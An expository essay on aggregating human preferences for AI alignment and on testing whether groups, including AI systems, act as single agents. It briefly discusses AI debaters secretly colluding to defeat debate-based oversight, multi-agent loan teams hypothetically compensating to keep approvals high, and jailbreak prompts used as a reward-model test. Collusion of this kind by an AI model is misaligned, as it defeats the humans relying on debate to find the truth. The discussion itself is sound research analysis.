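- Collective rationality: the group ranking covers every pair of options and is transitive, so a group that ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks A over B, so does the group.

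The difficulty can arise with only three voters. Suppose one ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Under independence, a rule can decide between two options using only which voters prefer each one. If it also treats voters alike and options alike, it has to settle all three contests in the same way. Siding with either the majority or the minority every time gives a cycle. The rule could avoid this by declaring three ties, but Arrow's proof shows that this kind of solution fails on other sets of ballots.

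A reward model can't produce a cycle, because it gives each response one number. It violates independence instead, and Conitzer and colleagues think any acceptable rule for combining rankings has to do the same to some extent. The alternative is to give each response a probability of being chosen, rather than pick a single winner. A maximal lottery sets these probabilities so that, whatever other response someone proposes, people prefer the lottery's pick at least half the time on average. For the three voters in the cycle, it chooses each option a third of the time. For the five people in the earlier example, it always chooses A, because A wins both its contests.

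Nash learning from human feedback, one of the main alternatives to RLHF, applies this idea to a whole language model. It trains the model against versions of itself, without the scores, toward a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can win more comparisons by changing only its own responses. A user who asks a contested question several times might then get different answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this could be fair, since any single answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations that matter to somebody.

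### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Rankings leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The majority then have a little less to read, but the others may miss out on college because they never hear about the grants.

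In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to offer a way to take this into account. Suppose each person has consistent preferences over gambles as well as over certain outcomes, so that they maximize the average of some utility function *U*, and suppose the group does too. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. Then the group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of its members' functions, apart from a constant:

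*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights has to be negative.

The group has to add its members' utilities to meet Harsanyi's condition that it should be indifferent when all its members are. Suppose one response gives each of two people a utility of 2, while another gives one of them 3 and the other 1. The totals are equal, but a developer who dislikes inequality might multiply the utilities instead, which favors the equal response by 4 to 3. Now suppose a coin toss decides who gets the 3. Each person can expect 2 on average, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the equal response. Multiplying still favors the equal response, because the product is 3 whichever way the coin lands, so it breaks Harsanyi's condition.

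A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions is a single utility maximizer, and in that sense an agent, but the theorem doesn't determine which agent because it doesn't supply the weights on the members' utilities. Suppose eight richer students each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and two poorer students each gain 10. With equal weights, the group gains 12 units and wants the information. If each poorer student's utility counts for less than four tenths as much as a richer student's, the group doesn't want it. Both weightings are consistent with the theorem. We also can't find the right weights by watching the students choose, because multiplying one student's utility function by ten leaves all of that student's choices unchanged. The sum means nothing until someone decides how one person's gain compares with another's loss, which is an ethical judgment.

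Annotators' comparisons contain even less information than Harsanyi assumed. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. Halpern and colleagues study how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that everyone's utilities lie on one scale from 0 to 1 and count equally, which fixes the weights by stipulation. They measure the loss by distortion, the best average utility a model could have given people divided by what it actually gives them, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Let η be how reliably people choose the response they like more. When η is large, the distortion of standard reward learning grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee distortion much below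 η/2, which Nash learning achieves.

Distortion gets worse as people become more reliable, because someone who never makes a mistake gives the same answer whether the difference between two responses is trivial or enormous. When people sometimes pick the worse response, their mistakes show that the two were close. Asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one helps a good deal. Under some assumptions about how tastes vary, the developer can then work out what kinds of annotators there are and choose how to weigh them.

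### Who votes, on what, and by which rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly whose rankings to use and how to combine them, and should draw on the work of social choice theorists, who have studied such decisions for seventy years. Ideally, everyone the system affects would have a say, but most developers have recruited whoever was available through online labor platforms. They could instead select a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their votes to someone they trust. It isn't clear that all votes should count equally, since some annotators know more than others about a given question.

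The developer also has to decide what people will vote on, since nobody can rank all the possible settings of a neural network. People can rank a few responses to one prompt, but the developer then has to generalize from those rankings to every other prompt. People could also vote on written principles, such as "be honest" and "be kind". Conitzer and colleagues mention a stranger possibility, in which each principle counts as a voter. A set of responses might be ranked once for honesty and once for kindness, and a voting rule would combine the two rankings.

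The feedback format should be natural for people to use, informative about what they value, and usable in training. Open-ended comments meet the first two requirements but are hard to train on. Sorting responses alphabetically would be easy for people to do and easy to train on, but it wouldn't show what they value.

The choice of rule can matter as much as the votes. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options:

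| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, elects A. The ranked pairs method, which here breaks a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, elects B.

One proposal is to add a visible voting step to RLHF. A jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a rule chosen in advance combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In a more ambitious version, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any response, then simulates a vote among a representative sample of the population. The simulation could run each time a user asks a question. This would make explicit how much each person's rankings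 count, so critics could object. But the simulated votes would be guesses, probably least accurate for groups with few real annotators.

If disagreement is deep enough, people could build several AI systems, much as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. Conitzer and colleagues warn that these systems may later come into conflict. A government that needs one system for the whole country doesn't have this option.

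### Reward models that overrule everyone

Borda count at least respects unanimity, which real reward models may not do. They have to score responses that no annotator has seen, so they calculate each score from features of the response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. They showed that for a wide class of loss functions, including the standard one, the best-fitting reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The model can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when the majority votes contain no cycles and the model could represent that ranking.

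Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with a one-voter example. In everyday terms, the voter is a person who cares a lot about accuracy and a little about friendliness. Response A is much friendlier than B and equally accurate. Response C is a tiny bit more accurate than B and a tiny bit less friendly. The person ranks A first, C second and B last. If there is a limit on how large the reward model's weights can be, the best fit puts nearly all the available weight on friendliness, because two of the three comparisons depend almost entirely on A's friendliness. B then scores higher than C, even though the person ranked C above B.

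This can happen even when developers don't impose such a limit. Where annotators disagree, a large gap between scores fits some of their choices very badly, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can persist even with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Changing the comparisons is more promising. In an idealized setting where the comparisons point evenly in all directions and the paired responses are all equally far apart, a weighted-sum model respects unanimity again, though it can still go against a consistent majority ranking.

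These proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Thousands of annotators will rarely be unanimous about anything controversial. Hollender and Kraiczy reply that the problem is more realistic when the voters are a few written principles. A response could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Ge and colleagues designed a rule, based on Copeland's, that considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Their rule also follows the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and the model can represent it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that works on real preference data, including data with cycles, and violates the two conditions less often than the standard model.

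Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep a record of the disagreement by giving each response a range of possible scores rather than a single one. They tested this method on comparisons in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness, but the data did not label which standard applied to each pair. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and it was almost as good at recognizing helpful answers to harmless prompts (66% against 68%). Using the bottom of the range comes close to giving the least satisfied voter a veto. That seems right for instructions on making a weapon, but on a political question it might rule out every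 answer.

### Asking the public

A better voting rule doesn't help much if the voters don't represent the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about unrepresentative contractors. A model trained on their pooled choices follows some implicit aggregation rule, but not society's preferences.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company, which develops Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation, to vote on existing rules or add their own. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the organizers condensed the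 results into 75 principles and compared them with the 58 that Anthropic already had. Researchers then trained one model on each list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) says the model trained on the public's list is probably the first language model fine-tuned on principles supplied by a group of people, and reports relatively little polarization.

The trial showed that the process was practical, but the organizers still turned the raw votes into principles, and that step can matter as much as the voting. Participants also voted on each rule separately, the procedure that led the three judges to contradict themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the company has since rewritten Claude's constitution, moving away from a list of simple rules toward a document meant to teach Claude how to think. Voting on such a document line by line would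 be harder.

OpenAI asked people to judge responses instead of rules. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it ran a fuller exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained why. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, the company's behavior specification. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

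An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with most of the rankings, or that most people agreed with nearly all of them while a minority rejected many. The figure also depends on how OpenAI's model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have read it differently. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review that considered risks participants hadn't been asked about, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It also expects to adopt fewer changes to higher-ranking principles, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

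Anthropic later surveyed far more people, but only to measure their attitudes. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for the survey in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. These answers count against the trials, since in each of them a company chose the questions and decided what to do with the results.

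Some political writers therefore want to take control of the process away from the companies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials still make the important decisions in private, and argues that any replacement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

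### The will of humanity as a target

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) go furthest in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, proposing that the most powerful systems, including governments and companies as well as AI, should aim at the "will of humanity". They start from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described a person's will as the last desire or aversion before acting. They define a person's will as all of that person's considered judgments about which possible futures they prefer, insofar as these determine what the person does. The will of humanity is the collection of everyone's wills, like a table with a row for each person. In practice, organizers would have to estimate it from surveys and online deliberation.

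They chose this target because they think humanity should keep and expand its ability to choose its own future. A very powerful system that aims at some other future takes that choice away. They add that the whole table is relevant only to systems that affect everyone. A town council, for example, should consult the rows of its residents.

Konya and colleagues say that a system still needs an aggregation function to turn the table into a decision, and they take no firm position on which function is right. Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems therefore still apply. If humanity consisted of the three voters in the cycle, the table would contain their three rankings, and whichever option a system chose, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

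People would also have strong reasons to manipulate the result. Conitzer and colleagues cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes. Suppose three people honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. If the organizers use the median instead, the result stays at 6 and the lie achieves nothing. This works because the ratings lie on a single scale, but possible futures differ in many ways. An online vote would also have to stop people from voting repeatedly under different names. Governments and companies might put a lot of effort into both kinds of cheating if the direction of a superhuman AI were at stake.

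A rule that gives everyone one equal vote can treat minorities the way the chatbot treated the low-income students. Training can make this worse. Halpern and colleagues explain that strong optimization tends to concentrate a model's output on a few high-scoring responses, so a view that 60% of people hold may appear in nearly every answer. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the students who need grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Letting local people decide local matters helps with some conflicts, but not with those that affect everyone, such as how fast to develop AI.

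It's also doubtful that an aggregate would be anyone's goal. "Humanity wants A" would be true under one aggregation rule and false under another, even if no one's opinion changed. The court's verdict also depended on its procedure, but a court has an agreed procedure and acts on what it decides. Humanity has no agreed procedure, and its members mostly act on their own wills, so attributing the aggregate to humanity wouldn't help us predict what people do. The aggregate would help us predict what an AI system trained on it does, so the goal would belong to that system and possibly to no human being.

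A defender could reply that this is true of most laws. A national budget may be nobody's favorite, but people accept it because they accept how parliament decided on it. Konya and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they call for a "universally legitimate" measure of humanity's will. This is a good reply, but it makes legitimacy depend on people accepting the aggregation rule, which the proposal doesn't provide. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, likewise treat aggregation as an ethical problem that better optimization can't solve. They also stress that values change. Concern for the environment, for instance, has grown, so a system that followed an earlier vote could soon conflict with what the same voters want now. Someone would have to decide how often to repeat the vote, and whether to give any weight to people not yet born.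 Other critics doubt that preferences are a good measure of what people value.

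## Testing whether a group acts as one agent: a learning algorithm and five voting countries

Treating a supermarket chain as one agent helps predict what it will do, but treating humanity as one doesn't. Such cases are easy to get wrong because almost any record of past behavior fits some goal. A better check is to change the circumstances of a group's members and see whether the group reacts as a single agent would if it had the goal that fits its past behavior. Jørgensen and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical test and applied it to a learning algorithm with two parts and to a simulation of five countries that vote on how much to pollute.

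### What counts as an agent

The test uses causal games, which model who makes which decisions and how each decision affects what happens next. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which the test builds on, gives the example of a mouse on a slippery floor. The mouse steps left or right, ends up on one side or the other, and either finds cheese there or doesn't. Each of these events has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that governs it. The rule for the step is the mouse's policy, the rule for its final position is how the floor makes it slide, and the rule for finding cheese is how often the cheese is on each side.

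Suppose the mouse ends up on the side it steps toward 90% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 80% of the time. Stepping right then leads to cheese 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and stepping left only 26%. If an experimenter changes the floor so that the mouse usually slides to the opposite side, a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will start stepping left, while a mouse that steps to the right out of habit will keep doing so.

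A policy is a best response to a utility function if no other policy would give a higher average utility while every other mechanism stays the same. Jørgensen and colleagues call something an agent with a given utility function if its policy is a best response to that function in all circumstances, including any that an experimenter creates. Even the habitual mouse meets this definition if its utility function is constant. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it behaves differently, given the same observations, in at least two sets of circumstances. The habitual mouse and Dennett's lectern both fail this condition.

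However, the condition excludes only things that never adapt, so a non-trivial agent needn't have an interesting goal. Something whose policy changed with the weather for no purpose would still qualify, with the same empty utility function.

### Two models of one group

The next step is to build two models of the group. The detailed model contains every member, each with its own decisions and goals, while the simple model replaces the members with one agent. Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, summarizes what the members do, for example by adding up the orders that a chain's shops place. The second, ω, summarizes changes that someone makes to the members or their surroundings, for example by converting bonuses for individual shop managers into a change in how much the chain values sales.

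The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every change *y* that ω covers,

*P*(τ(*V*) | do(*y*)) = *P*′(*V*′ | do(ω(*y*)))

Here *V* is what happens in the detailed model, *V*′ is what happens in the simple one, and "do" marks a deliberate change. On the left, we change something for the members, let them adjust to one another until they reach a Nash equilibrium, and then summarize the result. On the right, we summarize the change first, apply it to the single agent and see what the agent does. Both sides must give the same probabilities, including when nobody changes anything. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one.

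If the simple model is valid and its decision-maker counts as an agent, the group is a collective agent. The members don't need a leader or a shared goal. The group also doesn't have to be the same kind of object as its members, though some theories of agents made of other agents require this. An engineer could run an informal version of this test by blocking one way that moderation bots influence their users and watching whether the influence returns through another.

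### An actor and a critic that maximize reward together

Many AI systems that learn from rewards consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. For example, a delivery robot might choose between a high road and a low road, and receive a reward of 1 if the customer tips and 0 otherwise. The critic predicts a reward of *q*(*a*) for taking road *a*, and the actual reward is *r*. The actor's utility is *q*(*a*), so it picks the road with the highest prediction. The critic's utility is −(*r* − *q*(*a*))², which is highest when the prediction is exactly right. Neither part has the goal of getting tips. The actor's utility would be high if the critic greatly overestimated the reward, and the critic's would be at its maximum if it predicted no tip and the robot received none.

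The robot as a whole does seem to pursue tips, but a standard method of finding incentives can miss this. The method uses a causal diagram to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence. According to *Discovering Agents*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one can draw a reasonable-looking diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just machinery. The method then implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, which is plainly wrong. *Discovering Agents* avoids the mistake by treating the actor and critic as two agents. It also offers a simpler diagram with one agent that pursues reward, but doesn't prove that this diagram describes the same system.

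Jørgensen and colleagues prove this. Suppose the robot arrives on time 70% of the time by the high road and 30% by the low road, and customers tip 90% of the time if it is on time and 20% if it is late. The critic minimizes its squared error by predicting the average tip, which is 0.69 for the high road (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 0.41 for the low road. The actor takes the high road. A single agent that wanted tips would compare the same averages and make the same choice. If roadworks then cut the chance of arriving on time by the high road to 10%, the critic's prediction for that road falls to 0.27 and the actor switches to the low road, as the single agent would. The two models agree in this way for every combination of arrival and tipping probabilities.

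Tips are therefore an emergent goal of the pair, which is unsurprising because engineers build such systems to pursue reward. But the simple model leaves the critic out, so the proof doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions before the roadworks began, the actor would keep taking the high road, and assuming that the pair pursues tips would lead to the wrong prediction. The proof also assumes that the critic has finished learning. During training the critic can be badly wrong, and the pair may then pursue something other than reward.

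### Groups whose members never adapt

For safety, it would be at least as useful to know when a group can't be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one such result (Proposition 16). Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction of the group, each member has a fixed policy that doesn't respond to changes in any other mechanism, and the summary of what the group observes never merges two different observations. Then the group is not a non-trivial agent.

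To see why, suppose we have any two sets of circumstances in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, someone could create both in the detailed model. The members' policies are fixed, so the members respond to the same observations in the same way both times. The summary doesn't merge observations, so the same is true of the group as a whole. But a non-trivial agent has to respond differently between the two sets of circumstances in at least one such pair.

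The condition about merging observations is necessary because a crude summary can make a fixed policy look flexible. Suppose the boilers in a building come on whenever the temperature falls below 10 degrees, but an observer records the temperature only as below 20 or not. In January, most days below 20 are also below 10, so the heating is usually on. In September, most days below 20 are around 15, so it is usually off. In the observer's records, the building's policy seems to have changed, although every boiler followed the same rule in both months.

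Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI safety via debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate fails if the debaters secretly work together, and a theorem could sometimes rule this out. But Proposition 16 is hard to apply to language models because someone has to decide what counts as a policy. If the policy is the model's weights, it stays fixed after training, and the proposition may apply to a whole team of models. But a model behaves differently when its instructions describe new circumstances, and this could reasonably be called a change of policy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a related complaint in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, that *Discovering Agents* requires people to label by hand which variables are mechanisms.

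If termites follow fixed, inborn rules, a termite colony might also fail to count as a non-trivial agent. It repairs its mound when someone breaks it open, but it would be responding to new observations under an unchanging policy. Proposition 16 therefore doesn't show that a group of fixed programs is harmless.

### Two countries and a pollution tax

The second application concerns countries. Suppose each country chooses its own pollution level *q* to maximize

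*U* = *A*·*q* − *B*·*q*² − *D*·*Q*²

where *Q* is the world's total pollution. *A* measures what the country gains from polluting, for example through cheap energy, *B* how quickly those gains tail off, and *D* how much it suffers from the world total. A country does best where a little more pollution would neither help nor hurt it, which is where *A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ* = 0. Rearranging gives

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)·*Q*

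If two countries both have *A* = 4, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.5, each wants *q* = 2 − 0.5*Q*. Adding these together gives *Q* = 4 − *Q*, so the total is 2 and each country emits 1. If a tax in the first country then cuts its *A* to 2, that country wants *q* = 1 − 0.5*Q*, while the second still wants 2 − 0.5*Q*. The total falls to 1.5, with the first country emitting 0.25 and the second 1.25. The second country emits more because an extra unit of pollution does less damage when total emissions are lower. A forecast that held the second country's emissions fixed would miss this increase.

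A country's citizens each have their own gains and losses from pollution, and they vote, so the country itself has no *A*. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each citizen had a utility function of the same form as a country's, but with different numbers. They then lowered the citizens' gains from polluting by various amounts, as taxes or advocacy might, and compared how well a model with one agent per country predicted the results under different voting rules.

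Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their utility functions and the country picks the pollution level that maximizes the sum. In the standard version, each citizen pays for any loss their report causes the other citizens, which gives citizens a reason to report honestly. A sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so the country behaves exactly like an agent whose *A*, *B* and *D* are the totals of its citizens'. A tax that lowers the citizens' gains by 2 in total lowers the country's *A* by 2, whoever pays it.

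In median voting, each citizen votes for a pollution level and the country adopts the middle one, so the effect of a tax depends on who pays it. If three citizens want levels of 1, 3 and 8, a tax that makes the third want 5 leaves the country's level at 3. A tax can also make a different citizen the median voter, and that citizen may care more or less about world pollution than the previous one did.

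Under the random dictator rule, each country draws one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

### What the simulation found

The researchers trained a neural network to convert all the citizens' taxes into a value of *A*/*B* for each country. They assumed that taxes leave *D*/*B* alone, which is true for VCG but only a guess for median voting. They then used the equation above to predict pollution in 500 new cases. The baseline was to predict that the taxes would have no effect. These are the average errors, added up over the five countries:

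| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The citizens were the same throughout, so whether treating a country as one agent worked depended only on the voting rule. In theory the match under VCG is perfect, so the remaining error must come from the network.

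The random dictator fails because each draw gives the country a different goal, and knowing the taxes doesn't help anyone guess who will be drawn. After each draw, the country is still as coherent as any agent could be, because one person's utility function determines what it does. *Explaining collective agency*, a philosophical paper, argues against treating collective agents as black boxes and says explanations should take account of what individual members believe and intend. The random dictator illustrates this view, because an observer can predict the country's pollution well only by knowing which citizen is in charge.

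The good results for VCG and median voting are weaker evidence than they look. Rearranging the equation again gives *A*/*B* = 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)·*Q*), so whatever the five countries emit, some values of *A*/*B* make those emissions look like the choices of five rational agents. The network could have learned such values, because its inputs for setting each country's *A*/*B* included the taxes on every citizen in the world. In principle, it could have fitted any pollution levels that depended on the taxes in a regular way, even if the countries weren't behaving like agents.

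A tougher test would make each country's *A*/*B* depend only on taxes at home, so that foreign taxes could affect the country only through world pollution. The study comes closer to this in one step, where the researchers estimated *D*/*B* by taxing only foreigners and seeing how a country reacted. For VCG, this recovered the true values. Comparing the results with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any agents, would also help. The researchers describe the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism, which seems right.

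### Several goals that fit the same behavior

Even a well-designed test won't identify a single goal. Suppose a country emits 1 unit when the world total is 2. It might have *A* = 4, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.5, like the countries in the example. Or it might have *A* = 2, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0, in which case it gains less from polluting and doesn't care about the world total. Taxing its neighbor would distinguish these two goals, since the country would raise its emissions to 1.25 under the first goal and stay at 1 under the second.

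Other ambiguities remain no matter how many experiments we run. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, has long had this problem, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. So if a group passes the causal test, we know that a certain goal predicts its behavior under the interventions we tried. Another goal might predict the same behavior under those interventions but much worse behavior in other situations.

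Whether a group counts as one agent also depends on what we mean by rational. Suppose two departments of a company each choose between an old and a new file format. The company gains 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one and nothing if they differ, and both departments care only about the company's gain. If both use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in charge of both departments would always choose the new format. Under best-response rationality, then, the departments are not a collective agent even though they have exactly the same goal, while the actor and the critic pass the test with different goals.

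Jørgensen and colleagues show that the answer changes if each department reasons as a "first mover", assuming that the other will adapt to whatever it does. Each department then picks the new format, and the pair behaves like one agent. This could matter for AI systems because they may interact with copies of themselves or be able to read each other's code. Two copies of one model might coordinate in situations where two human departments would fail to.

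*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It recommends simulating many interacting agents to study how goal-directed behavior emerges. Its claim about measurement seems too strong. People have to choose the variables, the interventions and the kind of rationality, but once they have, whether the predictions come true is a matter of fact.

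Jørgensen and colleagues discuss teams of language models but don't test any. A test could start with the bank's loan team and the hypothesis that it tries to approve as many loans as possible. Researchers might tell the risk-scoring agent to be stricter and see whether the other agents compensate, perhaps by collecting more flattering documents, so that approvals stay high. One advantage of language models is that, as *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a researcher can describe a social situation in a prompt and ask for the model's response as many times as necessary. It is an open question which of these individual responses researchers would need to measure to predict the whole network's behavior.

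### Measuring how strongly a group pursues a goal

The causal test in its exact form gives a yes or a no, but most real groups are somewhere in between. MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded measure, which is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a goal with some degree of competence than by assuming it acts at random. For example, a mouse might see which side the cheese is on and go toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is −0.50. A coin toss scores −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went toward the cheese.

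The measure can cover several decisions at once, so a researcher could apply it to the joint decisions of a group. It also accounts for how hard a goal is to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simple grid world, the best policy for reaching it scored lower, because success at something easy is weak evidence of trying.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any predictable policy can get the maximum score, because its goal can be defined as taking the actions it takes. If the researcher doesn't measure what the group cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help separate true goals from ones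 that just happen to fit the observed behaviour, which is a reason to combine their measure with the causal test.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares what a model achieves on a task with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A model scores 1 if it uses them fully and 0 if it does no better than chance, so a weak model can still be fully goal-directed. This measure would be harder to apply to a group, because evaluators would first need to know the best its members could achieve together.

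### Recovering members' goals from what they do together

Other methods start from the group's behavior but infer the goals of its members. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward function for each agent from recordings of the agents interacting, taking into account what each expects the others to do. Applied to the delivery robot, such a method would ideally find an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. Those goals are correct, but they leave out the most useful thing to know about the robot, which is that it pursues tips.

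*Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) comes closer to testing the group. In its example, a radar operator is tracking several enemy drones and wants to know whether they are coordinating, meaning that no drone could do better without making another do worse. Any group that maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights, meets this condition, so the test looks for utility functions and weights that would make all the drones' observed responses optimal. One observation can't show whether they are coordinating, because it can always be explained by putting all the weight on a single drone and inventing a goal for it. With many observations under different conditions, a computer can check a list of inequalities, and if they have no solution, the drones aren't coordinating in this sense.

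A drone swarm that passes the test might still not be coordinating in any ordinary sense. As Snow and Krishnamurthy state them, the inequalities apply to each drone separately, so the drones would pass even if each pursued a consistent goal of its own and ignored the others. Similarly, shoppers in a well-functioning market can reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else, even if they never meet.

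### Looking for information that only the group has

The most developed experiments on language models test for coordination rather than goals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" by subtracting 5, the total drops by 50 and may overshoot, so the agents do better if they take different roles.

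Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. If two people each toss a coin, seeing one coin tells you nothing about whether the coins match, but seeing both settles it. One of the tests in the study measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts that error:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

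*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive result means the group's current error provides more information about its future error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the first condition got only the rules, those in the second also got a personality and a life story, and those in the third got all of this plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy was above zero on average in all three conditions. The guesses of small sets of agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in the third condition, where agents also had the most distinct roles. The instruction didn't make the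 groups significantly more successful. Synergy alone didn't predict success, but it did in groups whose members also had a lot of overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as alignment on a common goal.

The evidence for synergy relies on pooling many groups. In the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had results that were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, but combining all the groups gave a very strong result. A corrected version of the measure also indicated synergy. Three other large models gave similar results, while a much smaller one mostly failed to coordinate. Riedl acknowledges that the study used only one task and mostly measured pairs of agents, so it could have missed synergy among larger sets.

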